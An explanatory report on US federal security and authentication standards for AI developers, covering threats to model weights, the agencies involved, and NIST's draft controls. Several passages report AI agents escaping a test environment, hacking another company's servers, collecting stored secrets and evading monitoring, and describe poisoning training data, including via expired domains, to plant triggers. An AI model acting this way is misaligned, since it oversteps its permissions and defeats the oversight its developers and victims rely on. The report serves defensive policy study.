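# Federal standards for the security and authentication practices of AI developers

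## What does an AI developer have to protect, and what does authentication mean here?

Federal standards for the security of AI developers are the guidelines, agency rules, contract terms and laws in which the United States government sets out how organizations that build AI systems should protect them and check who or what is using them. There is no single code. Many of the technical documents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The same document may bind a federal agency that trains its own model and a company that sells one to the Army, but be optional for a start-up with no government customers.

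### What there is to steal or alter

A developer's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, explained the appeal of stealing them by comparing costs. Training two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, reportedly cost $78 million and nearly $200 million. A rival who wants to reproduce the weights needs that computing power, as well as the data and methods. A thief needs hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure fixed before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy, enforce usage limits on it, or recall it. By 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably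 two, in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly.

The size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model fills terabytes, so a security team can look for large unexplained transfers. Training methods can be much harder to detect leaving. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper, notes that some of the most valuable could be shared in a casual conversation at a party. Training code falls somewhere in between, since it can run to tens of thousands of lines or come down to a trick that an engineer remembers. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. Stolen weights give an attacker one working model, while a stolen method can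 improve every model the attacker trains afterwards, provided the attacker has the chips, data and engineers to use it. An attacker without those resources can still sell the method to someone who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider certain methods more strategically valuable than any single model.

Training data is a less obvious target for theft because, as RAND pointed out, developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from brokers. But an attacker who slips material into the training set can plant behavior in the finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a version of this attack in which a trigger makes the deployed model reveal its developer's secrets. Altered weights pose a similar danger, because a tampered model can still work normally in most respects.

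The computing cluster, the linked processors on which a developer trains and runs its models, is a target both for its processing time and for the weights stored on it. Its design is also valuable. The best-known criminal case in this field, against former Google engineer Linwei Ding, concerned the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

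Customer accounts are the asset that outsiders can reach most easily, because issuing them is part of the developer's business. A hijacked account can expose the customer's prompts and files. Accounts can also be used for distillation, in which someone sends a model millions of queries and trains an imitation on the answers. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of doing this through proxy accounts, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI later named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. One of them, Moonshot AI, allegedly drew on 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation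 of U.S. AI models*. Distillation doesn't require access to the weight file, so securing that file doesn't prevent it, and the developer has to work out who is behind its accounts.

### Who might take it

RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. The least capable is one person with some security training, several days and up to $1,000. A capable professional hacker might spend several weeks and $10,000. Organized criminals have around ten experienced people, several months and $1 million. Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies can field the equivalent of 100 specialists for a year on $10 million, and the most cyber-capable countries can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. A handful of top-priority state operations could involve 1,000 people and up to $1 billion over several years. Later RAND work matches a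 level of security to each class of attacker.

Money is a poor guide to some of the risks, though. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and staff who fall for a trick. These attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Insiders have little money but extensive access. RAND groups them with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Ding, an engineer, joined Google in 2019 and, prosecutors said, began taking confidential files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding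 insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret counts stand. Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The ruling bears on how to distinguish an insider from a foreign intelligence service. An employee can carry secrets toward a foreign country without working for its government, and a prosecutor may be unable to prove a connection that does exist. The distillation campaigns are similarly hard to classify, because the attackers are commercial rivals, some of which have a government's goodwill. According to CyberScoop, the American agencies' advisory describes Chinese leaders as tacitly encouraging the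 practice without directing it.

The newest source of risk is the developer's own software. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often with its own credentials. In July 2026 OpenAI was investigating how its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, and also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). In computing, a "secret" usually means a password or key that one program uses to log in to another, so an agent that collects secrets can pose as other programs.

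Such an agent does not clearly fit any of RAND's five classes. It has access like an insider's, but it has no career to lose and works at machine speed. Less dramatic leaks are also possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access might show employees material they have no permission to see.

### Authentication and authorization

Authentication means checking that a person, program, file or output is what it is claimed to be. One definition in NIST's glossary covers only verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before allowing access. Authorization means deciding what an authenticated person or program may do.

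Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, asks to copy a weight file to another server. She first logs in with a password, a physical key or both, so the system can verify that the request comes from her. This is authentication, and it establishes only her identity. The system then checks what her account may do with the file, which is authorization. Her job may require her to run the model all day without ever having a copy of the weights. RAND observed that most uses of the weights do not require free read access to the whole file, so a well-designed system can authenticate her and still refuse her request.

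The two checks fail in different ways. If a criminal has tricked the engineer out of her password, the system grants her permissions to the wrong person, and a stronger login method is the natural remedy. That remedy doesn't help when the thief is a real employee using his own account, as Ding was at Google. Against someone like him, a company has to rely on narrow permissions and on logs that somebody reads.

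Now suppose the engineer gives the copying job to an AI agent, which may use her credentials or its own. The server must then authenticate a program instead of a person, which requires identifying both the program and whoever it is acting for. If the server cannot distinguish the agent from the engineer, the log will record everything the agent does under her name.

Files and hardware also need checks. When the weights arrive, the receiving server should confirm that they match, bit for bit, the file the developer approved. The developer may also want evidence that the server is the machine it appears to be and is running the expected software. The server can provide this evidence in a signed statement called an attestation. (The term also covers signed statements that companies make about their own practices.) These checks can show that a file is the one the developer released, but a model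 whose training data was poisoned before release will still pass.

The last thing to authenticate is what the model produces. Someone who receives a picture or a document may want to know whether an AI system made it, and which one. This task is largely separate from protecting the weight file, although "authentication" covers both. Some definitions in NIST's glossary come from communications security and concern the validity of a message and its originator, which is closer to this problem than verifying a user's login is.

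### From guideline to law

Federal documents on these subjects differ in legal force as much as in content. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guideline | NIST or another expert agency | Nobody, until a law, rule or contract makes it compulsory |
| Executive order | The President | Federal officials and agencies; private people usually only indirectly |
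| Rule for agencies | The White House budget office, or the Commerce Secretary for certain NIST standards | Federal agencies |
| Contract clause | An agency, as a buyer | The company that signs |
| Regulation | An agency using power that Congress gave it | Anyone within its terms, including companies that sell nothing to the government |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Anyone within its terms |

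This ordering is only rough, and the executive order is the hardest to place. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an executive order can have the force of law only if it rests on the President's constitutional powers or on authority from Congress. A later President can generally revoke it, and Congress can cancel its legal effect if it depends on power Congress delegated. A company that plans its security around an executive order is therefore relying partly on the outcome of the next election.

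NIST publishes its computer security guidance as the Special Publication (SP) 800 series. Organizations outside the federal government can choose whether to follow these publications unless a contract requires them to, according to NIST's page about the series. A guideline can therefore become binding without any change to its text. Many of the publications use the word "shall", which can mislead newcomers because it marks only what a reader must do to carry out the guideline correctly. Whether anyone has to carry it out depends on some other document.

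For federal agencies, that other document is usually the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), a binding statute, or something issued under it. FISMA requires each agency to protect its information and systems. Under the original FISMA of 2002, which the 2014 act amended, NIST wrote FIPS 200, a final standard in the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) series. An agency applying FIPS 200 first rates a system as low, moderate or high impact, then selects security controls from the catalog SP 800-53 (NIST, 2006). A security control is a specified safeguard, such as logging every access to a file. The catalog by itself is guidance, but FIPS 200 requires agencies to choose controls from it. Agencies cannot waive a mandatory standard of this kind, according to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, though the FIPS series does not apply to national security systems. The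 budget office's Circular A-130, a binding policy for executive agencies, also supports and reinforces FISMA, as NIST notes.

A federal standard usually becomes binding on a company through a contract. SP 800-171, for example, covers sensitive but unclassified government information on computers that the government does not own. A company is free to ignore the standard until it signs a contract that cites it, after which failing to follow the standard is a breach of that contract.

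Congress can also start the process itself. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes two provisions that do this in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI technologies it adopts, and these will become requirements in the relevant procurement contracts. Section 6601 requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, but guidance alone doesn't bind developers.

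### The three groups of developers

Government developers are federal agencies that build, fine-tune or run AI systems themselves. FISMA and the rules under it apply to them directly, with separate arrangements for national security systems.

Suppliers are companies that provide AI or related services to an agency, or handle its information, under a contract. NIST explains that FISMA covers information and systems that support an agency's operations, even when a contractor provides or manages them. On its compliance page, NIST says more broadly that private companies with government contracts must comply with the act. The narrower wording is the safer guide to the act's scope because it ties the obligation to the agency's information and systems. On that reading, a laboratory that sells a chatbot to a federal department must secure the service the department uses, but the cluster where it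 trains its next commercial model may not be covered unless the contract includes it.

The third group is private developers without federal contracts. NIST's guidelines remain voluntary for them, and only a statute or regulation that covers private companies can impose a federal duty. Such rules already exist in other areas of AI. Kraus notes that Treasury regulations prohibit certain American investments in Chinese AI systems or require investors to report them. A company can belong to the second group for one product and the third for everything else it builds, so a federal contract is weak evidence that its most valuable weights are subject to any federal security requirement.

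## Which federal bodies write the standards?

No federal agency has the general job of setting security rules for AI developers. At least nine offices share the work, and most took it on as an extension of existing duties, such as writing computer standards, defending military networks, buying software or licensing exports. The offices that know AI best mostly publish guidance that is voluntary for private companies. An office's power to compel companies, where it has any, usually covers something narrower than security, such as sales to the government or transfers of technology abroad.

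### What each body may write

| Body | What it may write | Who gave it the task | Whom its documents bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's cybersecurity staff | FIPS standards and SP 800 guidelines | Congress, through FISMA and the National AI Initiative Act | FIPS standards bind federal agencies, except on national security systems; guidelines are voluntary for companies unless a contract cites them |
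| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST | Worked examples and practice guides | NIST, which founded it in 2012 | Nobody |
| CAISI, part of NIST | Guidelines, evaluations of models, testing agreements | The Commerce Secretary and the White House | Nobody; companies choose whether to sign an agreement |
| NSA AI Security Center | Guidance on protecting AI from foreign states | The NSA, which founded it in 2023, and later Congress and the President | No private developer |
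| CISA | Directives to agencies, advice to critical infrastructure | Congress | Directives bind civilian agencies; advice is voluntary |
| Office of Management and Budget | Circulars and memoranda | Congress, through FISMA and other laws | Federal agencies |
| General Services Administration | Terms for government-wide contracts, rules for approving cloud services | Congress | Companies that sign those contracts or seek that approval |
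| Defense Department | Contract clauses and internal rules | Congress, most recently in the fiscal 2026 defense act | Its own offices, and its contractors |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, part of Commerce | Export regulations, licenses and orders | Congress, through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone who exports the technology they cover |

NIST's AI work has a basis in statute. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law in January 2021 as part of that year's defense authorization (House Science Committee hearing paper, 2026). It directed NIST to support voluntary standards for trustworthy AI and to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. NIST describes its role on its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which now uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. The page lists research, testing, guidelines and standards, and help with putting good practice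 to use, but not enforcement.

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, assembles working systems from commercial products with the help of volunteer companies, then publishes instructions for building them. For example, a developer that wants to limit which staff can reach which servers can copy a whole design or take only the parts it needs.

The NSA and CISA divide responsibility for securing the government's networks. The NSA's director is the National Manager for the security of classified and military networks, while CISA runs cyber defense for most of the civilian government, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*, an overview by an organization that places technical experts in federal offices. CISA can issue directives that civilian agencies must obey. Both agencies' role toward private AI developers is mostly advisory.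 The NSA's AI Security Center is required by statute to write guidance on the theft of AI technology, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders it to form partnerships with companies that want them. These could include help with vetting staff and securing data centers.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes little technical detail itself and mainly requires agencies to use what NIST has written. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies buy from, so a single clause can apply to many suppliers. GSA also runs FedRAMP, the program that assesses the security of cloud services for agencies. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in 2022. The Defense Department writes clauses for its own contractors.

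All of these routes require the government to be the owner or the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, can regulate a developer that sells nothing to the government. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the Commerce Department directed Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. The letter calls the power behind the directive an "infrequently used authority"; Horizon identifies it as export control, with BIS in support. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had no quick way to establish its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic and the administration reached an agreement after 18 days of talks.

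The directive was binding and affected a frontier developer more immediately than any NIST guideline has. But it governed who could use the models, and export law is poorly suited to specifying how a company should store model weights or how its engineers should log in.

### How CAISI got its present role

Most of the argument over who should do this work concerns CAISI, which has never had a statute of its own. It grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order directed NIST to write a set of guidelines. It also used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs, including how they protected the model weights. This federal duty was binding while it lasted, but it only required reporting, so a company with weak security could have complied by describing it accurately.

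The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct.

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described it as the industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing and joint research.

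A month later, the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also asked CAISI, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to help American developers protect their inventions from hackers and insiders. The plan called for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to lead the creation of new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. CISA was to revise its playbooks for responding to cyber incidents to cover AI systems, and GSA was to build a shared toolbox for agencies that buy AI. The plan is final, but it is a statement of policy that directs officials and does not bind companies.

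CAISI then lost standing. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the government's voluntary testing of frontier models, left NIST with only a consulting role, according to Horizon, and gave the NSA a central one. By August, the NSA's leadership wanted access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

The center also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 the government dismissed a new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed the dismissal to the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The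 center stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By then CAISI's official name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although the older initials are still widely used.

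Two former officials told the Associated Press that the staff's new line to the White House was informal. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others expect the move to bring more attention, and perhaps more money. The critics' concern matters much more for published guidelines than for classified tests that only officials read, because companies adopt guidelines only if they trust the people who wrote them.

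### The bill to put CAISI into law

CAISI exists at the discretion of the Commerce Secretary, who can rename or reorganize it. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would also rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but keep the same initials.

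Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. For fiscal 2026, Congress had provided up to $10 million. Obernolte called the $20 million figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want the funding level to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed.

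At the same meeting, the committee also approved bills that would have NIST run a voluntary program for tracking AI flaws, support standards for establishing where digital content came from, and try out voluntary ways of documenting AI models.

The CAISI bill appears to have made no further progress by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a much broader AI framework that would also write CAISI into law. That draft is harder to pass because it would override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

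### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Trump calls it the Super Intelligence Force. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

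*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period. Counted from that day, the deadline is February 12, 2027. At the meeting, the members agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models and accountability for them.

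*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed at the White House in September. Michael will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards). The leaders also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." The meeting did not take up new laws or rules.

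The warning has no obvious penalty behind it. A presidential task force can coordinate agencies and make recommendations, but it can't write rules for private companies without authority from Congress. Its members have some of that authority in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC, for instance, can sue a company that deceives customers about its security. The task force seems to plan on using such powers, since *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that it is concentrating on current law. So far, it has not changed any binding rules for a developer deciding how to protect its weights this winter.

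### The dispute over capacity and coordination

Two days before the task force adopted its charter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios to ask for a coordinated national response. They said companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. The letter has no legal force, but it is the fullest bipartisan account of the current arrangement's problems.

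The senators want NIST, and CAISI within it, to write standards for advanced AI faster and to have the budget and technical staff to do so, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, quoted a passage on what those standards should cover, including the environments in which companies train, test and use advanced systems internally, and protections against agents that break out of those environments or exceed their permissions. Most federal security documents focus on systems that an agency owns or buys, so these standards would extend NIST's work well into AI developers' internal operations.

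They also want government testing sites at CAISI, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy, alongside universities and qualified private evaluators. Johnson noted that AI companies and auditors they choose now do almost all the testing. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in September that METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. Nondisclosure agreements limit what such researchers can say about parts of their work.

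The two senators put the complaint about coordination more bluntly in a second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on November 17. They wrote that the country has the expertise but lacks "a coordinated national strategy" to bring it together. They asked the task force for a plan that assigns each agency's responsibilities, sets milestones, and identifies the money and legal powers required.

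Horizon's overview of who does what on AI security has eleven headings, counting the whole White House as one, and none for GSA. Treasury, which had little to do with AI policy at the start of the year, now shares the lead on a classified test of models' hacking abilities. CAISI, which had been doing such evaluations, only advises on it.

The figures on money and staff also support the senators. ABC News reported that CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. Horizon reported in June that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Office of the National Cyber Director has a few dozen people for a very broad mandate. Support for a stronger CAISI comes from both parties and from industry. Senator Budd, a Republican, urged the government in June to let the center publish its research where possible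 (*CAISI Letter*, 2026), and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

The evidence that NIST is slow is weaker. The delay that the November letter describes is mostly in patching, where testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months. That is a problem for the systems' operators, and a faster NIST would only partly solve it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the work dispersed and mostly voluntary. The agencies have different expertise. The NSA knows how foreign spies operate, for example, and GSA knows which contract terms suppliers will accept. The important risks may also change. Horizon points out that the current agencies took the lead because frontier models changed cybersecurity first, and that an equivalent shock in biology would bring in others. A single AI security office designed in 2026 might end up specialized in cybersecurity.

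Anthropic's 18 days of negotiation are another reason for caution about central power. The lawmakers who complained about the episode accepted that the security concern may have been real. CyberScoop quoted their objection that even justified interventions can do wider harm when decisions are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable."

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, describes a version of the voluntary approach in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He expects the leading AI companies to form a self-regulatory organization that sets safety specifications and incident-response standards, while the government offers voluntary guidance and considers whether to add legal powers later. He thinks this can work, and that Washington should resist both overregulation and industry capture. But he thinks no one will trust the companies if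 they alone decide what safety means and who measures it. He would therefore use a national laboratory or a federally funded research center to bring in the security agencies' priorities, and open the organization to hospitals, banks, public-interest groups and allied governments.

Nguyen's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The comparison supports his case less than it first appears, because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve its rules. An AI company could leave a purely voluntary body if a security standard delayed a product. Nguyen allows for legislation as a backstop, and companies would probably comply with expensive security standards mainly because of that legislation.

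The senators' November letter would have NIST lead on standards and CISA spread defensive tools through critical infrastructure, largely in line with their existing roles. The senators want someone to assign the work and pay for it, not for one agency to absorb the others. The harder disagreement is over whether to impose requirements, and in the House it has become partisan. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on December 2 that, after the summer's AI break-ins, House Democrats want new security requirements for AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing the laws it already has. One of the bills now before Congress would create an Under Secretary for AI Security.

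## What security practices do the federal documents set out?

The finished federal security standards mostly cover computer systems in general, and the documents that adapt them to AI are mostly drafts. A developer who wants to follow federal advice in December 2026 has to combine the two. NIST wrote most of the documents in both groups, and the NSA and CISA have added shorter guides on particular problems.

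### How the documents fit together

The foundational document is SP 800-53, the catalog of controls from which federal agencies must choose. Each control has a code. AC-06, in the access control family, is "least privilege", which means an account should have only the access its work requires. A number in parentheses marks an enhancement, which strengthens a basic control. For example, SC-07 covers network boundaries, and SC-07(10) adds protection against someone smuggling data out. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, groups controls into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

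The catalog applies to payroll databases as well as AI, so NIST is writing control overlays to adapt it to AI systems. Each overlay is a selection of controls tailored to one kind of system. It can change a control's wording, fill in a value that the catalog leaves open (such as how often to scan for flaws), or explain how the control applies. Until October 2026 the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned an introductory volume, IR 8605, followed by overlays for predictive AI (8605A), generative AI (8605B), AI developers (8605C) and AI agents (8605D). A frontier developer would probably get the most from 8605C, since the others mainly concern organizations that use or fine-tune AI. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays and describes them as a starting point.

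*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is more general. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that lists 106 outcomes an organization should aim for. Each outcome describes a result, such as "users, services, and hardware are authenticated", and leaves the method open. The profile notes what AI changes about each outcome and proposes priorities from 1 (most urgent) to 3, with separate priorities for securing AI systems, defending networks with AI, and resisting attackers who use AI. This section gives the priorities for securing AI systems.

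The Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218, covers how a company makes software. Its supplement, SP 800-218A, extends it to generative AI and the most capable general-purpose models. For instance, task PS.1.3 in the supplement is to protect model weights from unauthorized access and modification. The 2023 executive order that called for the supplement is no longer in force, but the supplement remains NIST's main finished guidance for companies that train such models.

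A security team could use these documents together, with managers using the profile to decide what to fix first and engineers working from the controls. For example, the profile's outcome PR.AA-05 covers managing access permissions. Megas and colleagues list AC-06 among the catalog controls that help achieve it, and the overlay explains what AC-06 means for a training pipeline.

### What NIST has published so far

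NIST is behind its own timetable. In January 2026 it planned to release drafts of IR 8605 and 8605A by the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended on June 30. In May it expected the profile and the first overlay drafts by the end of the summer, and final documents by 2027. NIST updated the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on October 20, but the newest overlay document there was still the January outline. In the update, NIST announced a new name, COSIS, because an executive order of September 29 requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents already published keep their old titles.

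Similarly, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments" and shows three online working sessions in April and May 2026, but no new draft.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, control catalog | Final; Revision 5 dates from 2020, with an update in August 2025 | Federal agencies must choose controls from it under FIPS 200; voluntary for companies unless a contract cites it |
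| SP 800-218, secure software development | Version 1.1 final since February 2022; NIST issued a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 | Voluntary unless a rule or contract cites it |
| SP 800-218A, AI supplement | Final since July 2024 | Voluntary |
| IR 8596, Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Voluntary |
| IR 8605 series, AI overlays | Discussion outline for predictive AI, January 2026; no full draft of any volume | Voluntary |
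| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from the NSA, CISA and partners | Final, April 2024 | Voluntary |
| *AI Data Security*, from the NSA, CISA and partners | Final, May 2025 | Voluntary |
| Key practices for AI incidents, from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Voluntary |

The drafts are usable as checklists but are a poor basis for a contract. Megas and colleagues warn that they may change the profile significantly before finalizing it, and NIST describes the list of controls in its January outline as incomplete.

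### Training data and development environments

Megas and colleagues give priority 1 to ID.AM-07, which calls for an inventory of data. They want developers to know where each dataset came from and to record how the training software transforms it in memory, since the model may learn from data that differs from the stored file. They also recommend treating data suppliers as seriously as software suppliers. Under task PW.3.1 of SP 800-218A, developers analyze the data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training.

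*AI Data Security*, which the NSA and CISA published with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is more specific about how poisoning happens. Some very large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace the pages that the dataset's curator reviewed. The guide recommends that curators publish a hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, so that developers can discard downloads that don't match. This takes little effort and works well against replaced pages, but it doesn't help if a page was already malicious when the curator reviewed it.

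Task PO.5.1 in SP 800-218 is to separate the environments where people build, test and run models. NIST's overlay outline proposes related controls, including CM-04(01) for separate test environments and SC-39 for isolating processes from one another, but does not yet explain how to apply them to AI.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published more practical advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is written for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies recommend that developers discard infrastructure after one use and restrict how agents communicate with one another. Where possible, an agent should reach only network destinations on an approved list, and any traffic it needs should pass through a monitored gateway. Developers should also expect agents to "frequently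 locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities."

This last recommendation adds a purpose to test environments. Companies have traditionally separated testing from their live systems so that a mistake in one doesn't damage the other. Since the OpenAI breakout in July 2026, the separation also has to keep the software being tested from escaping.

### Model weights

AC-06 is the most useful entry in the overlay outline for protecting weights. NIST suggests giving training pipelines, the services that run models, and monitoring agents separate identities, and limiting each service account to the datasets, model files and computing resources it needs. Separate identities also make logs more informative. The outline proposes AU-02, on deciding which events to log, and AU-06, on reviewing the records. The profile gives logging priority 1, under PR.PS-04.

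The 2024 guide *Deploying AI Systems Securely* goes further by recommending that weights be kept in a highly restricted zone. It also suggests hardware protection, including a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for cryptographic keys). A frontier model is far too large to fit inside one, so in practice the module would hold the keys that decrypt the weights. The October practices add that developers should look for any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.

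Parts of the current drafts would serve a frontier developer badly:

- The outline applies SC-07(10), the control against smuggling data out, to deployment and maintenance but not to training. NIST reasons that the impact of theft may be lower during development. That may be true of a model that predicts equipment failures, but a frontier developer's most valuable weights are often the ones it hasn't released yet.
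- Megas and colleagues suggest, under PR.DS-10, that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it learned from and the data it can reach in use. A frontier model trained largely on public web pages would rate too low under this rule, because its value lies in what the training produced.
- The overlays assume a moderate-impact system. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption, and the theft of a frontier model could plausibly justify the high-impact baseline.

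These weaknesses exist partly because NIST started with predictive AI, and the overlay for developers comes later in the series.

### Testing before release

The outline contains several controls for testing. SA-11(02) calls for developers to keep their threat analysis up to date from development to deployment, and to track weaknesses in the model, its data and its tools. Under CM-04, a developer works out the likely effects of a change before making it. RA-05 covers vulnerability scanning, which NIST suggests at deployment and after any significant change to the model or its pipeline.

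SA-15(01) comes closest to a release test. Under this control, an organization sets quality metrics, which can include resilience against known attacks, and is not expected to deploy a model that falls short of them. But the organization chooses the metrics and the passing score, so two companies could satisfy the control with very different models.

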